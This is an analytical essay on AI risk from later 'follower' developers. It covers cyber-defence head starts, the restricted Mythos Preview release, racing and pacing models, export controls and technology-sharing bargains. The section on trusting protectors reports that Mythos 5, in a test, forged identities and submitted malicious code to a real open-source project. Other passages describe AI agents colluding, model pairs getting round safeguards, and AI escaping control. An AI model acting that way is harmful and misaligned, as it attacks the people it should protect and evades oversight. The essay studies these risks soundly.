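The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposed the term in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls roughly the same interval "preparation time".

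Toner argues that governments would have to watch more and more people to keep a dangerous AI skill from terrorists permanently, because any given skill keeps getting cheaper. She compares this to a world where a bomb needs less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land comes under suspicion. She would rather use the time before a skill spreads to prepare for it. Developers can allow more time to prepare by keeping their newest models private for a while, and researchers can do so by forecasting a dangerous skill before it appears.

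AISI estimates that open models trail by four to seven months in hacking. If defenders fixed 20 percent of the remaining weaknesses each month and nobody added new ones, 41 percent would remain after four months, 21 percent after seven, and 7 percent after twelve. If they fixed only 2 percent a month, 78 percent would remain after a year.

The danger falls more slowly than the number of weaknesses, because an attacker may need only one. If a network starts with 100 weaknesses and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding each one, the attacker's chance of finding at least one open weakness at the faster repair rate is 99 percent after four months, 89 percent after seven and 52 percent after twelve.

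Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. Very fast progress could bring several new dangers at once, or somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse. People have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves, so she is much less hopeful that adaptation would protect them from an AI that escapes control. The buffer is therefore more useful against malicious customers who misuse a follower's system than against a system that is itself malicious.

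### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest trial of the idea so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says the programme later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries.

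Anthropic says the model had already found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. It did nearly all of this without human guidance. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and agreed that the model was a major advance in building exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into an attack.

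Large organisations repaired many flaws quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser after testing it with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic reported on 22 May that companies had also used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code.

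Open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain, have been much slower to fix flaws. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or 12 percent. If all the reports had gone out in April, the repair rate would be about 2 percent a month. Many went out later, so the real rate is higher. However, a patch protects users only after they install it.

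After five months, the security company VulnCheck gave a bleaker figure, counting fixes for only 0.8 percent of findings. That was a percentage of everything the model had flagged, including thousands of findings that nobody had checked. By November the unfiltered list had grown to 37,966, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 94 percent of those to be real.

Some of the counts fell in November because many reports turned out to duplicate others, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier had complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. Anthropic says it withholds details because they would help attackers until the fixes are out. This is sensible, but it makes the programme hard to judge from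 outside.

Defenders had only a short head start. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks, and by late June a specialised version was beating Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on important hacking benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was free to download less than five months after the announcement. In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that the models they had wanted defenders to prepare for "have now arrived".

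### What harm followed

Anthropic had warned in April that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his argument from a few weeks earlier that the warnings were exaggerated. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, he had seen little public evidence of change. He thought that even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have accelerated existing trends in cybercrime without causing a disaster.

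By 30 October Lambert was more nervous. People were calling the month "Black October" because so many critical flaws had come to light, the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain, and hackers were newly suspected of stealing billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. He still largely stood by his view. Cryptocurrency firms have a long history of such thefts, and a wave of disclosures partly reflects defenders doing their job. Epoch AI likewise attributes some of this year's rise in disclosures of severe flaws to AI making them easier to find.

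Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a worse trend, in which suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen has an interest in the matter, because it is a defence contractor that argues for more spending on AI in cyber operations. The attacks came before GLM-5.3's weights were public, so that release can't have caused them.

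So far, criminals with a free model of roughly Mythos Preview's ability haven't brought down public infrastructure. Perhaps the large software companies fixed the most useful flaws in time. The low rate of open-source repairs suggests another explanation, that attackers need much more than a good exploit. Lambert points out that somebody with a working attack on Firefox still has to get victims to visit a malicious website. It is hard to know how much the buffer helped, because we can't observe what would have happened if such a model had been openly released in April 2026, and because only a few months have passed.

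### Whether defence keeps up as AI improves

Better AI helps both attackers and defenders search for flaws. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and attacks on software when both sides invest more. In both models, the extra investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

A small calculation shows why this can happen with software. A program has ten serious flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with the same probability. The attacker succeeds by finding at least one flaw that the defender hasn't fixed.

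| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker's chance if defenders fix all they find | Attacker's chance if they fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 39% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 95% | 39% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 9% | 99.9% |

When both sides are poor at finding flaws, they mostly find different ones, so better tools help the attacker find more flaws that the defender has missed. If both are very good, the defender finds nearly everything and leaves the attacker little to exploit. But the defender's advantage disappears in the last column, where half of the known flaws stay unpatched. Because so many open-source flaws are still unpatched, better detection alone could leave people in the dangerous scenarios in this table for a long time.

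Security fixes can also help attackers. Open-source developers usually publish a fix before it reaches users, and during this interval, known as the patch gap, anyone who reads the fix can work out the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the gap. Using only information available when each version came out, the model built a working attack on each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. An attacker could read files on a victim's computer just by getting the victim to load a web page.

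Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing power, and the fastest took 12 hours. No safeguard intervened. But the researchers had spent over $100,000 preparing and testing the Firefox attacks, and about as much again on similar attacks on Google's Chrome, which all failed. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a separate unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it.

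Both browsers now release updates every week, and a defender can keep a fix secret until it is ready to install. These ordinary engineering changes make the defender's problem look manageable for a browser with a professional security team. Open-source maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found, and their users then had to install the patch.

### Defenders who are left out

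A defence protects only the people who use it. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* warns that open-source developers and makers of the software that controls physical infrastructure may lack money and access to the best models. An attacker seeking maximum disruption can look for whoever is furthest behind. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they can't keep up.

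Z.ai used this problem to defend its own release, arguing that advanced tools should reach small security teams instead of staying with a few closed-model companies, as Baptista and Chen reported. This argument has some support. Hugging Face used Z.ai's earlier model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's test agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article called this claim overstated.

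Open release gives every defender the tools, but it ends the buffer immediately. Anthropic has tried a middle way, and since 6 October security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of access to its strongest models. This reaches more defenders than a list of partners does, but volunteers who have no time to fix the flaws already reported will gain little from better tools for finding more.

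Many useful preparations don't involve AI. Toner's examples include training critical infrastructure staff and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. These take years, so a buffer of less than five months would be too short to complete them.

### Whether the protectors can be trusted

An AI that searches software for flaws must also be able to attack it. In a July test by AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where developers share software. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic called the behaviour severe. AISI, which ran the test with the model's hacking safeguards off, said in October that no harm resulted, but the model had targeted open-source maintainers, whom such a model is supposed to help.

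Even an honest earlier system can miss faults in a follower's system. Goel and colleagues found that language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If the earlier system and the follower's system come from similar training, the earlier one may overlook the error that makes the follower's system dangerous, and adding more checkers with similar training would help little.

People currently check the protecting systems' work. Outside firms reproduce Claude's findings before most serious flaws are reported to maintainers, and this is the main reason for the large backlog of findings. If defenders let AI check and install its own patches, they will move faster but depend much more on its honesty. The trade-off gets harder with systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, because people may no longer understand the work they are checking.

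### When one success is enough

Software is an unusually favourable case for defenders. Once a good patch exists, millions of machines can install it within days, and an attack on one bank doesn't normally destroy the others. There is no comparably fast way to protect people from a new virus. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and even with an exceptionally fast effort, Britain didn't begin vaccinating the public until December.

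A contagious pathogen can also spread from a single release. If 100 groups each had an independent 1 percent chance of making and releasing one, the chance of at least one release would be 63 percent. And discovering how a virus infects human cells doesn't by itself make those cells resistant to it.

Toner therefore suggests measures that would work against many pathogens, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing broad antiviral drugs. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had described its models as close to being able to do this. She hopes newer AI could, to some extent and in some cases, design treatments for diseases made with older AI. Manufacturing and clinical trials would still limit how soon people could use the treatments.

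In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists had found an easy way to make a nuclear explosion, such as passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Cities could hardly have survived, because any large population includes a few people who want mass destruction. His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in important ways. The world now has little ability to prevent such crimes or to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary widely.

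Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody has the evidence to be confident that it's false.

If a follower's AI made something like the easy bomb available, a longer buffer would help only if a defence were possible. Otherwise governments would have to prevent every attempt, and Bostrom considers extremely thorough surveillance and much stronger global governance as ways to do so. Both would be dangerous in the wrong hands. This is a strong reason to work out whether a defence against each capability is possible before assuming that earlier systems will supply one.

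### Dangers that no single system causes

Using many systems can also create dangers that a single system wouldn't. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. Agents with compatible goals may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents may collude when people need them to compete or check each other.

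Interactions between simple programs have already caused harm. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs reacting to one another helped push American share prices down by about 9 percent, though prices mostly recovered within minutes. The economists Assad, Clark and colleagues found that German petrol stations' profit margins rose when two local rivals had both apparently adopted pricing algorithms, but not when only one had. Collusion would especially weaken the case for using earlier AI systems to guard against later ones if the earlier systems cooperated with a newcomer.

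People can also combine two systems to do something that neither would do alone. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes experiments in which a strong model solved the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a harmful task and a weaker, less restricted model did the rest. The pair succeeded far more often than either model by itself. A leader's model can therefore make a follower's less restricted model more dangerous, even if the leader's model has strong safeguards.

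These risks don't fit a model that gives each developer a safety level. If two systems are each perfectly safe on their own, with a safety level of 1, every rule for combining their risks gives a total of zero, but the two might still start a conflict. Adding protectors can also add danger because the number of possible pairings grows quickly, from 10 among five systems to 45 among ten. If each pairing had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe (an invented figure), ten systems would carry a 36 percent risk even though none was dangerous alone.

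AI could also harm people more gradually, without an accident or attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. People could lose influence as AI replaces them in these roles, even if every system does what its user asks. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that doesn't, and a government that draws its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Wealth and political power would then reinforce each other, since the winners could also shape the laws.

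This risk doesn't come from any one developer winning, and no developer's precautions prevent it. It also has no obvious date, so a model can't represent it with a single random draw for catastrophe when a developer wins, or by setting the hazard to zero when a system is finished. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include it among five catastrophic risks from advanced AI, along with takeover by misaligned AI, misuse, preventive war and a cascade of smaller disruptions. They argue that technical work on alignment eliminates only the risk of takeover, although aligned systems might help with the other four.

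Kulveit and colleagues' argument is more speculative than the evidence about hacking. A slow loss of influence would give voters time to notice and object, and trustworthy AI could help them understand what was happening and organise a response. But each step might look profitable or convenient, and by the time most people objected, they might have little bargaining power left.

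## What risk from followers does to the case for racing, slowing down and sharing

Many people who want a careful developer to win the race argue that somebody will build transformative AI anyway, so it should be whoever is least likely to cause a catastrophe. How strong this argument is depends on what happens when a less careful developer finishes too.

### What coming first is worth

Suppose a careful developer's system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a reckless rival's has a 30 percent chance. Let c be the chance that the first success ends the danger from the other developer. If the systems fail independently and the careful developer comes first, the chance that there is no catastrophe is

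0.9 × [c + (1 − c) × 0.7].

If the careful developer comes first, its system has to work for things to go well, and then either the danger ends or the rival's system has to work too. If the reckless developer comes first, the chance that things go well is 0.7 × [c + (1 − c) × 0.9], where c is the chance that the danger ends once the first system works. The chance is higher by c × (0.30 − 0.10) when the careful developer comes first, even if the systems share causes of failure.

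Racing usually makes development somewhat less safe. The last column of the table covers the case where the careful developer can win only by rushing, which raises its own risk from 10 percent to 20 percent. It compares winning that way with coming second without rushing.

| c | No catastrophe, careful first | No catastrophe, reckless first | Gain from coming first | Gain if winning requires rushing |
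|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 76.5% | 66.5% | 10 points | 1.5 points |
| 0 | 63% | 63% | none | −7 points |

Rushing and winning is better than coming second only if c is above about 0.41, and rushing doesn't guarantee a win. If rushing raises the careful developer's chance of coming first from 30 to 70 percent, and the developer deploys its rushed system even when it loses, rushing lowers total risk by 1 percentage point when c is 1 but raises it by 3 points when c is 0.5. The rival may also rush in response. When c is 0.5, an increase in the rival's risk from 30 to 35 percent would erase the table's 1.5-point gain from rushing and winning.

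The value of c may also depend on who wins, because a careful developer might be less willing to stop others by force. If a careful winner had a 20 percent chance of ending the danger and a reckless winner an 80 percent chance, survival would be almost equally likely whichever came first.

These inputs are invented, and the calculation leaves out who holds power afterwards, which many supporters of racing care about most. A country might accept a somewhat higher risk of catastrophe to avoid living under a rival's permanent rule. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that losing is much less frightening if the winner can't dominate everyone else, because the losers may catch up. A winner too weak to stop other developers is often too weak to rule them, so a low c tends to weaken the political reason for racing as well as the safety reason. However, a winner might dominate other governments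 and still miss a hidden AI project, in which case a low c would weaken only the safety reason.

### When every developer thinks it is the careful one

A developer that distrusts a rival's safety has an extra reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals the damage from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two developers' chances of building a safe system. If the damage is 10 and a developer puts its own chance at 90 percent and its rival's at 70 percent, the premium is 2. If deploying costs 1, that developer will want to deploy first even if the technology itself is worthless.

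The premium grows with D, so the people most afraid of a catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry. Each developer's beliefs about itself also matter. If two developers each put their own chance of success at 90 percent and the other's at 70, both will rush, and at least one of them is wrong. Tan lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI as people who have each justified going fast on the grounds that they are more careful than others.

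Tan's game ends with the first deployment, which amounts to setting c to 1. If rivals can still deploy afterwards, the premium must be multiplied by c, so a c of 0.25 cuts it from 2 to 0.5. A developer worried about its rivals should therefore work out how it would stop them before treating their recklessness as a reason to go faster.

Amodei rejects this description of Anthropic's strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), he writes that a "race to the top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition for staff and customers to spread them, not building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. That strategy doesn't depend on closure, because it tries to make the followers' systems safer. Amodei admits that the example is more persuasive when it comes from the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

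### The suicide region

In Tan's winner-takes-all example, with a 50% chance of safety and a deployment cost of 1, the players deploy once the technology is worth 2, however large the possible disaster, D, is. But if D is 10, a player expects to gain from deploying only once the technology is worth more than 12. Between 2 and 12, each player expects to lose by deploying but does it anyway, because it expects to lose even more if the other goes first. Tan calls this range the suicide region. A larger D raises the upper limit but not the lower one, so the region gets wider as the possible disaster gets worse.

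The result changes if the follower keeps part of the prize. Let S be the follower's share, π the chance that the system is safe and I the cost of deploying. The players then deploy when the value of the technology reaches

I / [(1 − 2S) × π].

| Follower's share | Value at which players deploy | Value at which deploying pays on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12 |
| 25% | 4 | 16 |
| 40% | 10 | 20 |
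| 45.5% | 22 | 22 |

A modest share therefore does little. The region disappears only when the follower gets about 45 percent. At that share, the players also wait as long as a planner who counted both players' losses would want. If D is 100, the follower has to get 49.5 percent for the region to disappear. With an equal split, nobody gains by going first, and the threshold becomes infinite.

Tan has in mind a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to share extraordinary profits from AI. The difficulty is that the winner has to pay after it may have become strong enough to refuse. A follower could also keep part of the prize without relying on a promise, by building its own system and competing. That would make losing the race less frightening, but it would also add a second dangerous system, which Tan's formula does not include. If the loser will deploy regardless, the total danger is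 much the same whichever developer deploys first, and the size of the disaster again does not affect the decision about when to deploy.

Liability would instead lower the payoff from deploying. A developer would post a deposit before deploying and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. In the model, the deposit has to be twice D to remove the suicide region, and Tan concedes that no company or state could post that much for a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still discourage some deployments, and unlike a share of the prize, it could apply to the second and third developers as well as the first.

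### Opposite conclusions from a weak lead

If being first doesn't end the danger, winning may be worth less than people think, or a leader may need a longer lead to protect itself and everyone else. People who have thought about the problem draw both conclusions.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw the first. They begin with a payoff table that represents the case for racing. Two countries get 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. They lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 because winning may not bring dominance, and raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 because the countries could gain by cooperating. With these changes, racing is better only if the rival races.

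With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will do the same. The paper treats only the order of the payoffs as meaningful, so that threshold is an illustration. It takes no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because it considers that certainty unrealistic. Racing makes the rival more likely to race, so it can bring about the contest the country feared.

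Their other argument is about safety research, much of which tests whether a system is too dangerous to build or release. A developer that can't risk stopping gains little from knowing the answer. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

Amodei's conclusion is closer to the second. He considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he expects well-made AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. But he also thinks AI is now advancing too fast. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower progress so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Its plan combined cooperation with China on safety with continued export controls. These are compatible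 if a country can use its lead to be cautious, since the further ahead it is, the longer it can wait.

The disagreement is partly about how much waiting is necessary. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If that is right, no realistic lead would give enough time for caution, and an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that America is serious, then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, Lifland would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing.

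Smaller precautions need much less of a lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the proposed safety rules would cost American companies perhaps 1 or 2 percent, compared with their tenfold advantage in computing power. So a leader could easily follow testing and reporting rules, and perhaps delay by some months, and still stay ahead, but it probably couldn't delay by years.

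The case for racing also depends on what the lead is for. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that advocates seldom specify which capabilities the lead is in, how large it has to be or how long it must last. A slightly better model doesn't give a country more factories, energy or engineers. If AI became powerful enough to make those things irrelevant, Bauschard questions the assumption that the United States would still control it.

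### Slowing the spread of capabilities

Export controls on chips, better security for model weights, limits on distillation and restrictions on open weights each block a different route to followers.

Anthropic argues for export controls in an essay about American and Chinese AI in 2028. It calls computing power the most important ingredient of advanced AI and argues that democracies have a substantial lead in it because of their own innovation and export controls. It says their main task is to avoid squandering that lead. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, though the argument doesn't depend on its motives.

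Follower risk is a better justification for this policy than simply winning. In Gan's simulation, slower diffusion lets the leader pause for longer and lowers the risk, provided that the first success ends the danger. But in the small model above, delaying the rival changes nothing when c is 0, because the rival's system is just as dangerous when it arrives. Delay helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare defences or make the later system safer. If the leader doesn't slow down when export controls are tightened, its lead grows without any gain in safety.

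Controls also create political problems. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American chip rules drew Japan and the Netherlands into the contest with China against their will, and both still resist parts of the rules. Controls that depend on reluctant allies may not last, and they give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry.

Protecting weights from theft has the fewest drawbacks. It takes away nothing that anyone had a right to, and without it a thief could wipe out any lead the other measures produced. It is also useful both to people who favor racing and to people who favor slowing down, since a company can't safely slow down if its model could be stolen next week.

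Slowing the leader can slow followers too, but only to the extent that they copy the leader. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) argues that limits on American companies would also hold China back, because less capable American models would give Chinese companies less to draw on.

### The case for open models

A more basic objection to restricting open weights is that it leaves a few companies or officials in charge of who may use the best AI. The AI Daily Brief said that such proposals all rely on some person or body to decide who gets access to intelligence, but give no reason to think those people would be safer or wiser than anyone else. One critic it quoted thought Amodei was refusing to see the danger of concentrating that control.

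Open models reduce this danger. A company that can download a strong model doesn't have to pay whatever the leader charges, and a competitor can build on the model without first raising billions of dollars. Nobody can take the model away, so people have an alternative if the leader starts to favour some customers or censor others.

The small model shows why this conflicts with safety. A c of 1 means that the winner, or the rules that govern it, can stop every other developer. That power is good if the alternative is a catastrophe, but it is also the kind that supporters of open models are trying to prevent. Somebody who thinks a permanent monopoly on AI would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe could reasonably prefer a lower c.

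Like the other benefits of openness, greater competition has to be weighed against the harm a single user could do, such as starting a pandemic. One compromise is for a developer to let many people use a model through its own servers without releasing the weights, which spreads the economic benefits while keeping some safeguards. But the developer can still set the price and refuse customers, so this addresses the worry about competition only if there are several such developers or a regulator guarantees access.

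### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Leaders can also offer to share some of their discoveries with followers who stop trying to build transformative AI. Stafford and Trager (2022) model this bargain in *The IAEA Solution*. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't making bombs.

In the model, two states collect discoveries one at a time. Each discovery brings economic benefits and might be the one that produces transformative AI. Research is expensive and sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. Under the bargain, whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one of its older discoveries, and the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, the race resumes.

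The laggard gets a steady supply of technology from the leader without paying for research, and the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. Accidents are also less frequent, because only the leader is experimenting and the laggard receives technology that the leader has already tested.

The bargain may work only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it holds if the laggard is two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, the laggard would rather try to win, and at three or more, the leader is confident enough to stop sharing. A larger penalty for losing can help the bargain hold. When they reduce the penalty from 4 to 1 in this example, the leader has less to fear from a race and refuses to share at any gap.

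This complicates the case for slowing diffusion. Export controls could make a bargain possible by widening a very small gap, but widening it further could end the leader's interest in a bargain. A plan to cooperate with China while keeping export controls, like Amodei's, has to keep the gap from being too small or too large, and nobody knows what size would work in practice.

Paying the laggard to stay out is sometimes less reliable than sharing technology with it. As the leader pulled ahead, it would have less reason to keep paying. The laggard would foresee this and resume the race while it still had a chance. A windfall clause has the same problem, since the payment comes due when the loser has the least power to demand it. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to rejoin the race.

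Stafford and Trager find that some bargains survive even if the leader can't see whether the follower is doing secret research, or the follower can't see what the leader has discovered. But their game ends when one state builds transformative AI, so they assume that the follower poses no danger after that. If the follower could keep developing AI, years of help from the leader would have brought it closer to a dangerous system of its own. The agreement would have to continue after the leader had succeeded, when it might no longer see a need to share.

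The nuclear precedent is encouraging on this point, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty restrained followers after the leaders had the bomb. The first American and Soviet drafts banned only the spread of weapons. Countries without them objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots, and the final 1968 treaty promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now make nuclear weapons, and nine have them.

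The treaty isn't the only reason more countries haven't built nuclear weapons, since many rely on an ally's weapons for protection. Some studies find that civilian nuclear help made countries more likely to seek a bomb, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty made this less likely. The best objection to sharing AI technology is similar: help meant for peaceful uses could spread dangerous capabilities. Civilian reactors and bombs require different equipment, but the chips and methods that improve a medical AI may be just as useful for building a dangerous one.

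Sharing only safety methods avoids much of this problem. In the example of the careful and reckless developers, with the careful one first, shared methods might cut the rival's risk from 30 to 20 percent. If c is 1, this adds nothing, because the rival never has the chance to cause a catastrophe. If c is 0, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe rises from 63 to 72 percent, while coming first doesn't improve that chance. The less likely closure is, the more a leader gains by helping its followers to be safe. In Gan's simulation, too, risk under independent closure is lowest when the follower adopts much of the leader's safety research.

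The main danger of sharing safety methods is that a small improvement in safety can tempt a cautious follower to deploy, as Stafford and colleagues found. This is more likely between states that are only mildly hostile. Bitter enemies are more likely to be deploying already, in which case an improvement makes them safer. Sharing may therefore do the most good between bitter enemies, who are the least inclined to share.

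It can also be hard to share safety methods without sharing anything else. The United States gave the Soviet Union basic nuclear safety technology in the early 1960s, but sharing more complicated methods requires scientists from both sides to work closely together, which makes it harder to keep other secrets. A technique that makes an AI follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product and possibly a better weapon.

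### Limits on every developer

Limits that apply to every developer can reduce both the leader's risk and the follower's. When c is 0, a rule that cut both developers' risks in half would raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 63 to 81 percent. If only the careful developer obeyed it, the chance would rise to 66.5 percent. Where the first success doesn't end the danger, most of the benefit comes from getting the less careful developer to obey, and that developer is the hardest to persuade.

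Amodei's November essay proposes five elements for an American law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI improving AI, and a slower pace of development. The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to build the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the proposed wait is 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A 90-day wait before each of three successive models would add up to about nine months if no other progress happened meanwhile. Most estimates put the American lead over China at roughly that long or shorter.

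Several of Anthropic's rivals like the general idea. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the September essay within a day, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026), while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already opposed slowing down. Neither the American nor the Chinese government took up the call at that point. But the American government has shown it can restrain its own companies, since in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's.

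The two governments have done much less together. Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and notes that a White House accord on superintelligence supports placing evaluators inside companies. A hotline could stop an accident from becoming a military crisis, but it doesn't limit what anyone builds.

The usual objection to a slowdown is that limits on one country help the other. Leavy (2026) makes this objection in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. It is strong if the first success settles everything (c = 1), because a rule that made the careful developer come second would then lower the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 90 to 70 percent. If c is 0, losing first place would not reduce safety, though a country might still lose power and wealth. People who oppose a slowdown because China would win are therefore relying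 on a high c.

Others distrust the people proposing the limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is leading to the worst outcomes, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A rule that keeps developers in their current order benefits whoever is ahead. Public regulators could reduce this problem by writing the rules themselves and applying the strictest ones to the most capable systems, so that most of the burden falls on the leader.

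The hardest problem is a developer that refuses to cooperate. Major powers have rarely, if ever, given up a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. In an open letter quoted by The AI Daily Brief, staff at the leading AI companies say the world still lacks "the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace". Tan warns that inspections could also backfire near the end of the race, because a lagging developer that learns its rival is about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system at once. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a guaranteed share of the prize.

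Without an agreement, states might try to restrain one another with threats. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal called mutually assured AI malfunction, under which any state that saw a rival heading for superintelligence would sabotage the project, or bomb its data centres as a last resort. This would apply to leaders and followers alike, and no state would have to win the race first. But it works only while dangerous AI requires large data centres that others can find, and one mistaken attack could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might give states time to cooperate but can't say whether it would make the world safer overall.
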